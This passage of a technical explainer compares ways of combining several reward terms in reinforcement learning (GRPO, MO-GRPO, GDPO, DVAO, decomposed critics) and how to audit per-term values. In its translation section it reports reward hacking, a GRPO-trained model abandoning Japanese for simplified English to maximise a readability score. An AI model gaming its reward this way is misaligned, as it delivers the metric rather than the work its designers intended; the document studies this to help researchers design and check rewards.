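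Ichihara and colleagues first tested the effect of noise. They built a game with 50 possible actions and three reward terms, and added noise to the terms with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. They also subtracted a tenth of the first term from the second. GRPO and Dr. GRPO improved the two less noisy terms slowly or not at all. The same action is best, on average, for all three terms, so the game required no trade-off between them. GRPO did badly because noise in the first term obscured the other two.

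Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each term separately within the group and then adds the results:

Aⱼ = Σₖ (rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

With K uncorrelated terms, each now has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its spread. For two terms that is 0.71.

The translation experiments involve a real conflict. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easy Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (a metric called BLEURT) and another for readability (jReadability). GPT-4o-mini, another language model, then compared the translations with those of the untrained model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were the most striking:

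| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum of the two | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The GRPO-trained model got its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually by no longer writing in Japanese. In the example Ichihara and colleagues give, it answered with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

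The theorem helps explain why accuracy went down as well. On test texts, the Llama model's readability scores varied roughly three times as much as its accuracy scores. If the same ratio held within groups and the two scores were uncorrelated, accuracy's correlation with the advantage would be about 0.32. But the scores tended to move in opposite directions during training. At that ratio, a correlation between them below −1/3 would make accuracy's correlation with the advantage negative, and GRPO would favour less accurate answers.

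The sum in the table, however, suggests that the problem was the reward itself. GRPO reached the highest total of the four, and did so with the other two base models too, so it was the best at maximizing the reward as written. The designers had in effect treated a 0.01 gain in readability as equal to a 0.01 gain in accuracy, although nobody had compared the two scales and the readability measure gives English full marks. MO-GRPO gave better translations by changing how much the two scores counted relative to each other.

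Two further results support this view. In English-to-Chinese translation, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's figure dropped to 1.2%, and its win rate came within three points of MO-GRPO's. They also measured each reward's mean and spread once, on older data, and kept those values fixed throughout training, which prevented the reward hacking nearly as well as MO-GRPO did. Dividing by fixed spreads amounts to choosing better weights, which the designer can still read off. But spreads differ between kinds of text, so values measured on one dataset may not suit another.

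Normalising rewards can also leave a model almost unchanged. When Ichihara and colleagues paired a reward model that scores long answers higher with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed either score. They argue that staying close to the original model is the right outcome when two rewards conflict and both matter. That seems fair if the designer wants an even balance, but it is an odd default for a designer who wants to improve one of them.

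### Different answers, same score

Liu and colleagues, whose length experiment opened the puzzle about weights, arrived at nearly the same remedy from another direction. They noticed that GRPO maps different results to identical advantages. Take two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, they are again −0.71 and +0.71, although the second answer has now met both aims instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the size of the group.)

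The GDPO algorithm normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by its weight and adds them up. It then normalises the sum across all the prompts in the batch, so that the signal doesn't grow with the number of rewards. Before this last step, the first pair gets ±0.71 and the second gets ±1.41.

A group of four answers shows what else changes. Suppose one answer is correct but long, two are short but wrong, and the last is long and wrong. With equal weights the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0:

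| Answer | Correct | Short | GRPO | GDPO before batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.37 |

Equal weights mean that an accurate but wordy answer and a brief but wrong one are equally good. GRPO can score them the same, which Liu and colleagues criticise in a plain-language summary of the work for the ICML conference in 2026. GDPO favours answer A only because correct answers are rarer than short ones in this group. If two answers had been correct but long, one short but wrong, and one neither correct nor short, GDPO would have favoured the short one by the same margin.

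The complaint about 0 and 2 is stronger, because whenever a group's totals differ at all, GRPO rescales the differences to the same overall size and so treats big and small improvements alike. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) train models to describe images, with scores for precision, coverage and language. They prove a version of the collapse for continuous rewards. With the competing answers held fixed, any two sets of scores with the same weighted total get the same advantage under GRPO. They found that normalising each score separately gave better captions.

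GDPO mostly did better in Liu and colleagues' own comparisons. On a tool-calling task with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs, it reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO also omits, correct formatting stayed at 0%. This is probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so formatting errors had little effect without normalisation. In a coding task with three rewards, GDPO kept about the same pass rate as GRPO while reducing bugs and over-length answers.

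### Why lowering a weight did so little

The length experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-7B. Before training, 85.6% of its answers to AIME problems ran over 4,000 tokens and 55.4% were correct. Liu and colleagues then trained it with a correctness weight of 1 and four different length weights. They also ran the same sweep with a conditioned reward, which pays for length only when the answer is correct. Each cell below gives AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit:

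| Length weight | GRPO, plain reward | GDPO, plain reward | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

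The plain-reward columns show the flat response described earlier. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model tends to maximise the easier objective whatever the weights. This fits the training curves of a smaller model, whose length score was nearly perfect within about 100 steps.

But a perfect learner might have done much the same. GRPO with a length weight of 1 cost the model 5.2 percentage points of accuracy and brought 83.5 points' worth of answers under the limit. Each correct answer lost bought about sixteen short ones. The weighted total therefore goes up whenever

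w × 83.5 > 5.2, or w > 0.06

All four tested weights are at least four times that. Average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 68.3%, so the trade is worth making there at any positive weight.

This is a rough calculation from the published benchmark figures, and Liu and colleagues did not make it. It treats AIME as the training task, although the model trained on other problems. Training also cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, whereas the benchmarks allowed 32,000. The cap probably strengthens the case for short answers, since it would have made some of the original model's long correct answers fail in training.

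The flat response between weights of 1 and 0.5 also makes sense when we consider individual questions. Suppose a long answer to a question is correct with probability *p* and a short one with probability *q*. The long answer's average reward is *p* and the short one's is *q* + *w*, where *w* is the weight. The long answer gets more reward on average only if the extra length raises the chance of being correct by more than *w*. This is impossible at a weight of 1. At 0.5, the increase must exceed fifty percentage points, and there may be very few questions where it does. More questions qualify at 0.25, where the over-length share begins to rise.

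So the main mismatch may be between what the designers intended and the weights they chose. Someone who wouldn't give up five points of accuracy for brevity should have set the length weight below 0.06, but the sweep went no lower than 0.25. If the model still cut its answers short in a run at 0.03, and accuracy fell as before, that would be good evidence that training had overridden the weight.

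Training wasn't perfect either. At a weight of 1, GDPO's model was both more accurate than GRPO's and more often within the limit, so GRPO had missed an outcome that was better on both terms. No choice of weights explains that. And accuracy under GRPO did climb at every step as the length weight fell, from 50.2% to 53.3%, which suggests that the weight was doing something. (That year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a few points could be luck.)

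### Paying for one aim only when another succeeds

Under the conditioned reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is. A long answer still earns *p* on average, but a short one earns *q*(1 + *w*), so which one is favoured depends on the ratio of their chances of success, *p*/*q*. On a hard question where length raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, the plain reward with a weight of 0.25 favours the short answer, 0.35 to 0.30. The conditioned reward favours the long one, 0.30 to 0.125, and would do so even at a weight of 1.

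The results in the table are consistent with this. The models wrote long answers to far more of the AIME problems and got more of them right. With GDPO and a weight of 1, accuracy reached 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, while the share of over-length answers still fell to 12.3%. On MATH, an easier benchmark, only 1.4% of that model's answers ran over, so the extra length went mostly to hard problems.

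Liu and colleagues add that the weights become more predictable under the conditioned reward. This is clearly true for GRPO, where the over-length share rises with each cut in the weight, from 29.2% to 51.2%. But for GDPO on AIME, nearly all of the change comes from the first cut, from 1 to 0.75, and the next two have little effect.

A designer can use the same method for other pairs of aims. Ye and colleagues, for example, reward their captioning model for good language only if the caption's length falls within set bounds relative to a reference caption. They wanted to avoid a penalty for every extra word, which can push a model towards the reference length before it has explored anything else. The drawback of conditioning is that a secondary aim earns no reward when the main one fails. That is reasonable for brevity but would be a poor choice for safety, because an agent that fails at its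 task should still avoid hurting anyone.

### What normalising does to a weight

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes a drawback of separate normalisation most exactly. It shows that, under simplifying assumptions, GDPO gives term k a weight of wₖ/σₖ on each prompt, where wₖ is the designer's weight and σₖ is the term's standard deviation among the answers to that prompt. The trade-off the designer set between terms therefore changes from one prompt to the next, depending on how much the model's answers vary on each term.

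Normalising a penalty removes information about its severity. A penalty that is either 0 or −1 gives the same normalised scores as one that is either 0 or −1,000. Ichihara and colleagues present this insensitivity to scale as an advantage, and it is one when a neural network scores politeness on an arbitrary scale. But if a designer has worked out that a crash should count as much as 100,000 km of driving and has written that number into the crash term, normalising removes it. Even a graded penalty loses much of its meaning, because a group whose only crash scratched a bumper and a group whose only crash killed a pedestrian produce the same advantages on that term. To keep the number, the designer has to apply it as a weight after normalisation, and even then it multiplies a quantity that varies with the group.

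Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare events more weight. If one answer out of 16 violates a rule, it lies 3.9 standard deviations from the group's mean, whereas if eight do, each lies only 1 away (3.75 and 0.97 with the sample formula). Subtracting the mean alone would give 0.94 and 0.5, so the division roughly doubles the disparity. The push against each remaining violation therefore grows as the model gets closer to perfect compliance, which a designer might welcome for serious violations but not for trivial ones. Olaleye and colleagues note that the effect is slight in groups of four, where the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reward can take only two nonzero values, 0.50 and 0.58.

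GDPO is more likely to magnify small differences when a reward is continuous. In Olaleye and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, the length reward ranged only from 0.61 to about 0.76 among answers that earned it. When all four answers in a group earned it, GDPO scaled those differences up to the same spread as the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers suspect that some of GDPO's training optimized for this noise, though they did not test this separately.

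### Terms that overlap

Normalising each term also doesn't correct for terms that measure the same thing. In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues argue that GDPO treats the terms as independent, so it counts redundant aims twice and handles conflicting ones badly. After normalisation, term k's covariance with the summed signal is k's weight plus every other term's weight multiplied by that term's correlation with k. If three terms each have weight 1, and two have a correlation of 0.9 with each other but none with the third, the covariance is 1.9 for each of the overlapping terms and 1 for the third. Gupta and colleagues transform the rewards to remove the correlations, then combine them with non-linear rules. They report mathematics accuracy 1.5% higher than GDPO's on average, with 1.5 times the token efficiency.

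Removing correlations in this way, which statisticians call whitening, can turn a positive weight negative. Olaleye and colleagues' own method whitens the normalised terms and then applies the weights. They proved that with two terms weighted *a* > *b*, the smaller weight becomes negative when the correlation exceeds 2*ab*/(*a*² + *b*²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, that threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights on the two normalised terms are 2.94 and −2.01.

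This happened when they trained a small model on school mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for also stating it in a set format. The format reward required a correct answer, so the two rewards were almost the same. Over 500 steps, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. The format reward was meant to encourage formatting, but the algorithm trained the model to avoid it. Making one reward conditional on another is likely to produce such correlations. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes another method that whitens rewards after normalising them, which reduces correlation but isn't strictly guaranteed to remove it.

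Olaleye and colleagues say that the right way to treat correlated rewards depends on what a weight is for. If it applies to the raw rewards, as an exchange rate does, correlation needs no correction, and summing before normalising, as GRPO does, respects the weights. If it applies to what is distinctive about each reward, the rewards should be whitened. A weight can also mean the covariance that each term should have with the final signal, which requires a different formula. An engineer can't tell whether an algorithm has respected the weights without first choosing one of these meanings.

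The results don't show that any one method is best. With three or four rewards, whitening gave a higher weighted reward in training than GDPO in all ten paired runs. On new problems, however, whitening was no more accurate than GDPO with three rewards and about three percentage points less accurate with four. Plain GRPO matched or beat GDPO on new problems with two rewards and with four.

### Replacing or adjusting the weights

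An older method, MO-MPO, does without reward weights. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* for simulated robots and similar control tasks. For each reward term, the algorithm works out how the policy would change if only that term mattered, and limits the size of the change. It then trains a single policy to fit all of these changes. The designer expresses a preference by giving one term a looser limit than another. Multiplying a reward by a thousand has no effect, because the limit applies to the change in behaviour, not to the reward. The designer no longer has to compare units, but also gives up the exchange rate between rewards. Knowing how far safety may move the policy at each update isn't enough to work out how many seconds of delay a near miss is worth.

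*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two more recent methods, which keep a weighted reward but let the algorithm adjust it during training. The first keeps the designer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor whenever training finds a compromise between the terms that improves on earlier ones. All terms get the same factor, so the exchange rates between them don't change. The second uses no human preferences. It starts with equal weights and, at each step, raises the weight of any term whose gradient (the direction in which that term would move the model) is large and points the same way as the others.

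With rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, the weight on conciseness soon dropped from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Under GRPO, these changing weights gave an average accuracy of 83.6% with 650-token answers, while the best fixed weights gave the same accuracy with 831 tokens. The final weights reflect what was still worth learning, so they don't show how much each objective matters. Lu and colleagues' fixed-weight runs were as unresponsive to the weights as Liu and colleagues'. In one set of GRPO runs, accuracy weights of 0.5, 0.334 and 0.25 gave accuracies of 83.2%, 83.2% and 83.7%.

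Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, describe their method as a dynamic one that strengthens terms with high variance. It normalises each term as GDPO does and then multiplies each by wₖσₖ, divided by the sum of these products. The multiplication undoes the normalisation. Written out, as in the paper's own appendix, the advantage is

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ(rₖⱼ − mean(rₖ)) / Σₖ wₖσₖ

The numerator of this fraction is the same as GRPO's. The denominator is at least as large as GRPO's, and the difference is greatest when the reward terms conflict. Within a group, DVAO therefore keeps the designer's exchange rates but takes smaller steps on prompts where the terms conflict. For example, with two uncorrelated terms of equal weighted spread, DVAO's advantages are 71% as large as GRPO's.

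The smaller steps seem to help. On five mathematics benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model and equal weights, DVAO reached 42.2% accuracy with 99.9% of answers within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for GRPO on the weighted sum. GDPO reached only 13.4% accuracy in the same test, below the untrained model's 25.8%. Yet separate normalisation without GDPO's final batch step scored 38.8%, even though Liu and colleagues had found that this step makes training more stable. GDPO also did reasonably well in Jiang and colleagues' tool-calling tests. Its low mathematics score may therefore owe more to some detail of the set-up than to GDPO itself, but it is a reason not to treat GDPO as a safe default. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that DVAO may also give too much weight to a reward whose variance is mostly noise.

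### A weight that did what it should

Weights can also work as designers expect. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to decide whether LinkedIn should send a user a notification. Its reward was a weighted sum of site visits, notification clicks, and −1 for each notification sent. They treated each weight as the value of one unit of its metric (the exchange-rate reading) and based the starting weights partly on earlier experiments on how each metric affects long-term goals.

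Prabhakar and colleagues tested four weights for the visits term, left everything else unchanged, and trained ten agents at each weight because single runs vary. As the weight increased, the agents sent more notifications and gained more predicted visits, the trade-off the designers would expect. The researchers estimated these outcomes from logged data and hid the numbers on the axes for commercial reasons, so the size of the effect is unknown. In a separate check on six policies, their estimates of volume and visits agreed well with live tests.

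The task probably helped, because the agent makes a separate decision about each notification for a very large number of users, and some of those decisions are always close to the borderline. A slightly higher value for a visit tips a few more of them towards sending, so the total number sent rises a little. The warehouse robot has only one decision to make, so its behaviour stays the same until the weights change enough to reverse that decision. The language models were far from the borderline on most questions, at least for length weights of 0.5 and above. Prabhakar and colleagues also used a different training method, a form of Q-learning on the weighted sum itself, with no group normalisation to rescale the terms.

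## Learning a separate value for each reward term

A standard critic predicts a single Q-value for each action. For the warehouse robot, it would predict 8 for the short route and 7 for the long one, without showing that the difference comes from energy use. A critic with a separate output for each reward term would show this, but only if all the outputs predict the results of the same policy.

### Why the values add up

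Take any fixed policy, and let Qᵢ be the return to expect from it on term i alone, before weighting. Then:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ) ]

= w₁ E[ Σₜ γᵗ R₁ ] + … + wₘ E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rₘ ]

= w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

The first line is the weighted reward written out. The second holds because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the terms are correlated, and the third follows from the definition of Qᵢ. For the short route, the per-term values are 1 for delivery, −0.2 for safety and −10 for energy, so the weighted sum is 10 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

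The second step works only if every average is over the same possible futures, so all the terms need the same policy and discount factor.

Because the per-term values don't include the weights, a designer can also recalculate the current policy's value under new weights without further training. MacGlashan and colleagues caution that this doesn't predict what the agent would do if someone retrained it with those weights.

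### When the parts describe different policies

One well-known method breaks the condition on purpose. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, use a network with one output, or head, for each reward term. The agent takes the action with the highest sum across the heads. Training, however, moves each head towards its own target:

yₖ = Rₖ + γ max Qₖ(s′, a′)

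The maximum over the next action a′ selects whichever action is best for term k alone. Two heads can therefore base their predictions on different next actions, although the agent can take only one. When different actions are best for different terms, the sum of the heads' predictions tends to be too high.

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how badly this can fail. An agent between two goals can stay put or go to either goal, which ends the episode. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to a goal is worth 1. If the agent stays, the first head predicts 0.9, because the agent could go to the first goal next, and the second head predicts 0.9 for the second goal. The sum is 1.8, so the agent stays. The same calculation applies at every step, so the agent never moves. With equal goals, this happens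 at any discount factor above 0.5.

Van Seijen and colleagues knew that choosing actions by the sum of the heads' values generally doesn't lead to the best policy. They learned a separate value for each term because a single term often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value easier to learn. Their agent scored above human level at the video game Ms. Pac-Man. In a simpler game about collecting fruit, their best results came from training each head to predict the returns of moving at random. Those predictions add up to the total return of moving at random, because every head evaluates the same policy, but the agent follows a different one.

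The mismatch is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know an agent's priorities. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained three kinds of agent in a small grid world with cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, where they could compute the correct per-term values exactly. The hybrid agent reached the cell directly below a treasure, then walked into a wall until time ran out. Its gold head predicted extra gold for any action that kept the episode going, and its treasure head predicted that the treasure would still be available afterwards. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the episode and any chance of collecting gold. The agent never collected that gold, so its values would have misled anyone who read them as a forecast.

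### One next action for every part

The repair is small. Juozapaitis and colleagues first find the next action that is best for the whole sum, then use it in every part's update:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σₖ wₖQₖ(s′, a′)

Qₖ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qₖ(s, a) + α [ Rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a⁺) ]

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the estimate. The paper's version has no separate weights, which is the same as setting each wₖ to 1. In the two-goal example, a⁺ is one of the two goals. Staying now has a value of 0.9 in one head and 0 in the other, so the agent goes to a goal immediately.

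Laroche and colleagues had already analysed nearly the same rule and proved that if every part sees the full state, the total changes exactly as it would in ordinary Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues also proved that each part converges to its correct value if the algorithm stores values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. Neither result guarantees anything for neural networks, although the networks trained this way in the grid world had almost no error by the end.

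Every head needs the full state as input, which is easy to overlook because giving each head only the variables in its own reward term seems efficient. An energy head that doesn't receive people's positions can't predict when the robot will take a longer route to avoid them.

An older solution uses the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that this on-policy version, based on an algorithm called Sarsa, leads to a globally optimal policy, whereas separate Q-learning for each part does not. The drawback is that the agent sometimes acts at random during training to explore, and the learned values include the results of those actions. If a robot's random moves cause near misses, its safety values will underestimate how safe the finished robot is. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that exploring less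 doesn't solve this, because comparing actions requires good estimates even for those the agent rarely takes.

A method's name doesn't reliably show which update it uses. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-headed critic as a hybrid reward architecture, but both heads predict returns under the robot's actual policy, so their predictions sum to the predicted total return. To identify the update, an auditor should check which next action the training target uses.

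### SAC-D, step by step

The updates above require finding the best next action, which is simple when there are only four actions to compare. A robot that sets the torque of several motors has infinitely many possible actions. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the policy, to produce actions to which the first network, the critic, assigns high values. MacGlashan and colleagues introduced SAC-D, which adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), one of the most common of these methods.

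The basic change is to give the critic one output per reward term, store the rewards as a list instead of a sum, and train each output on its own term. The next action in every target comes from the current policy, so all the outputs estimate values for the same policy.

SAC also pays the agent a bonus for keeping its actions unpredictable, which stops it from settling on one behaviour too early. The policy is trained to maximise the designer's rewards plus this entropy bonus, so leaving the bonus out would make the parts add up to the wrong total. SAC-D treats it as one more term:

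Rₘ₊₁ = −γα log π(a′ | s′)

In this formula π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of the next action and α now sets the size of the bonus. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the minus sign, which would turn the bonus into a penalty for exploring. The paper's own formula for SAC has it.)

A policy trained to choose actions with high predicted value will also choose actions whose value is overestimated, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower prediction. When each critic predicts several terms, the lower prediction can be chosen separately for each term or by comparing totals. Suppose one critic's weighted predictions are 10 for delivery and −3 for safety, a total of 7, and the other's are 9 and −1, a total of 8. Taking the lower number for each term gives 9 and −3, a total of 6, which is below both critics' totals. SAC-D compares the totals and takes every term from the critic with the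 lower one, so it uses 10 and −3.

Finally, the outputs share most of one network, so an update that improves one can make another worse. One variant of SAC-D uses the existing method CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent), which looks for an update that stays close to the average update and most helps whichever output would improve least. In practice, it gave less weight to outputs with very large errors. CAGrad's weights affect only how the critic learns, so the policy still maximises the designer's weighted sum.

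MacGlashan and colleagues compared the variants with SAC on eight simulated control tasks: one spacecraft landing, two versions of a walking-robot task, and five tasks with other robots that run, hop or walk. They ran each method ten times per task, using settings published for SAC in earlier research. They measured training speed only on the harder version of the walking-robot task.

| Method | Lower prediction chosen by | CAGrad | Result compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
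|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Total | No | – | 174 |
| Naive SAC-D | Each term | No | Clearly worse overall | Not given |
| SAC-D | Total | No | Similar or slightly worse, except on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D with CAGrad | Total | Yes | Slightly better overall, more variable | 26 |

The last variant's slight overall advantage comes partly from the harder walking task, where it did much better than SAC. MacGlashan and colleagues repeated that comparison with a different training set-up and got the same result, but they don't claim to know when splitting the value will help. The main drawback is that training with CAGrad was almost seven times slower than with SAC, partly because they used a general-purpose solver.

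SAC-D without CAGrad failed on Ant, a four-legged robot that rarely falls over, even before training. A fall ends the episode, which cuts off all future progress, energy penalties and survival bonuses. The critic had been trained on so few falls that its predictions for them were far off, and these errors destabilised the rest of its learning. Plain SAC may have been less affected because rewards and penalties partly cancel in a single total. Removing falls from the task improved both methods and mostly closed the gap between them. This is a problem for using per-term values to study safety, because serious accidents are also rare events that end an episode.

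Critics with several heads have since been used in other algorithms, with differences that affect how to interpret their values. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) adds one head per reward term to PPO. Each head predicts the return from a state, not from a particular action, so it can't directly compare two actions. MacGlashan and colleagues also point out that predictions are less closely linked to decisions in methods that train the policy on measured returns, as PPO largely does.

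Munn and colleagues also balance gradients, but in the policy. If a penalty for high torque conflicts with progress on the task, their algorithm removes the conflicting part of the penalty's update. This improved on ordinary PPO by an average of 4.6% across 13 simulated tasks, but the weights alone no longer determine how the agent trades torque against progress.

### Agents that are already trained

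Often the agent has already been trained and nobody stored the rewards separately. Retraining it with a new critic would produce a different agent. Instead, one can run the existing policy and measure the reward it collects on each term.

In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) learned a separate value for each reward term of two network controllers. One controller picks the quality of streamed video, with a reward for picture quality and penalties for quality changes and stalling. The other sets how fast a computer sends data. They ran each policy in a simulator that replays recorded network conditions and calculated the discounted return for each reward term. They then trained a separate neural network to predict those returns from the state and the action.

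Some runs began with an exploratory action before the controller took over. These runs are essential because without them the predictor would have little data on the actions the controller avoids, and could not be used to explain why the controller avoids them.

The predictor had smaller errors than two methods that simulate futures on demand, for every reward term and for both chosen and rejected actions, when tested on network recordings it had not trained on. It was less consistent as an alarm. It caught long stalls, and the simulation methods caught none of these in the video tests, but those methods detected more of the large changes in quality. When Patel and colleagues trained the predictor alongside the controller, one or the other always got worse.

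CrystalBox needs the policy, a simulator with realistic recordings, and a reward function that already returns each term separately. It works best when every term gives some reward at every step. If a term gives a reward only once in a thousand runs, most of its training data will be zeros.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the reward function returns only a total. The system gives the function's code to a language model, GPT-4.1, which rewrites it to return each part separately, with a name. It then simulates the policy from the state in question and shows the reward the policy receives on each part over time. The test case was a controller for four connected water tanks, whose reward penalises errors in two water levels and sudden changes to the pumps. The method needs the reward code, the policy and a simulator, but no training.

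The system's weak point is the rewritten code. A second model evaluates generated code, but its published prompt covers only alternative policies. Kim and colleagues report no test of whether the parts sum to the original reward. The 96.7% accuracy they report is for matching users' questions to the right tool.

An engineer can test the sum by running both versions of the function on a few thousand recorded steps and checking that the totals agree to within rounding error. The totals would still agree if the model had swapped the names of the two tanks, but the engineer can catch this error by changing one water level at a time and seeing which part changes.

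The forward simulation can also mislead. Kim and colleagues simulate the most probable future, which is reasonable for water tanks that behave predictably. But the most probable future on the warehouse robot's short route contains no near miss, so the safety value would be 0 instead of −0.2. Averaging 100 simulated trips would give about −0.2, with a standard error of 0.04.

CrystalBox's approach is the safer of the two for an audit because the per-term rewards come directly from the simulator and the auditor can measure the predictor's error on new data. If only a few decisions matter, it is even safer to avoid the predictor by having a person split the reward code into its terms, check the split, and average many simulated runs from each decision.

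These measurements estimate what will happen if the agent takes an action, while the outputs of SAC-D's critic are the predictions that shaped the policy during training, including any mistakes. If a robot avoids a safe corridor because its critic wrongly predicts collisions there, the measured returns will show that the corridor is safe, but only the critic's predictions will show why the robot avoids it.

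### Checking predictions against returns

Whichever method produced the per-term values, a designer should compare them with the returns the agent collects. The designer runs the policy, records every term at every step, and computes each term's returns backwards from the end of the episode. The return at a step is the term's reward at that step plus γ times its return from the next step. The designer can then plot each return against the value predicted for the same step.

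Each term's prediction needs its own check, because an error of +2 on one term can cancel an error of −2 on another in the total. Episodes cut off by a time limit also need care, since their recorded returns leave out any later rewards. Ordinary runs test only predictions for the actions the policy chooses. To check a prediction for a rejected action, the designer has to force that action once and then let the policy continue, as in CrystalBox's exploratory runs.

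MacGlashan and colleagues found two faults this way in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Their agent already landed well, so they could not have detected either fault from its score.

The first involved the reward for landing. Near the end of each episode, all the predictions went flat. That was right for most terms, but the return on landing should have kept rising, because the simulator gives the reward many steps after touchdown. The agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the critic can only predict one number throughout. If the reward is 100 and the wait is 40 steps, the correct value at a discount factor of 0.99 climbs from about 67 to 100.

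The remedy was a new input that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving. A test compared two predictors trained on 2,000 recorded episodes, one with the new input and one without, on the last 25 steps of 200 new landings. The typical error was 1.05 with the input and 5.61 without it, and the correlation between predictions and returns was 0.996 with it and 0.52 without.

The second fault was in the crash term. This term is only ever a penalty, so its value can't be above zero, but the predictions drifted back and forth across zero after the agent had learned to land. The drift was worst when the researchers cut the store of past experience from a million steps to 20,000, probably because few crashes remained in it. They fixed the sign by capping the training target at zero and penalising positive predictions, but this didn't change how well the agent flew.

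The cap makes the values easier to read, but it guarantees only that their sign is correct. A critic that has become inaccurate about crashes can still predict −0.1 where the correct value is −20. An auditor should therefore compare the size of a capped critic's predictions with returns from episodes that end in a crash, forcing some crashes if necessary.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found a more extreme case in the same task. Their hybrid agent predicted huge positive values for penalties such as the one for speed. They traced the error to the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's parameters. It produced small positive values early in training, and these grew because each prediction feeds into the targets for others. The error would have been very hard to notice if the agent had predicted only a single total value.

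Potential-based shaping terms provide another check, because the cancellation described earlier determines their correct values. If the potential is zero when an episode ends, the value of such a term is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does next, so any difference in the learned value between actions is an error.

### Language models without a critic

GRPO trains no critic, so a language model trained with it has no learned value to split by reward term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that with PPO, a value head attached to the language model usually predicts future reward, including the penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

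Researchers have used separate value heads with language models. *One Model for All* (2026) adds a value head for each reward to a 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. *Beyond Compromise* (2026) uses a critic with several heads to calculate a separate advantage for each preference at every token. There is some evidence from image generation that separate heads help the critic itself. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), they gave better results on all three rewards than one head that predicted the rewards together.

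With GRPO, the nearest substitute is a log of each reward signal for each answer. The training program has to record the signals before adding them up, because nobody can recover them from the advantages. Liu and colleagues found that different results can have identical advantages. If one reward depends on another, such as a length bonus that only correct answers can earn, the log should also include the underlying measurement.

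These logs can provide some of the information a critic would. A language model usually gets its rewards at the end of an answer, so a signal's average score over all the answers to a prompt estimates that signal's value at the start of the answer. The estimate for one prompt is rough, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points for eight answers and a 50% chance of success. But averages over thousands of prompts reliably show which signals are rising and which are falling.

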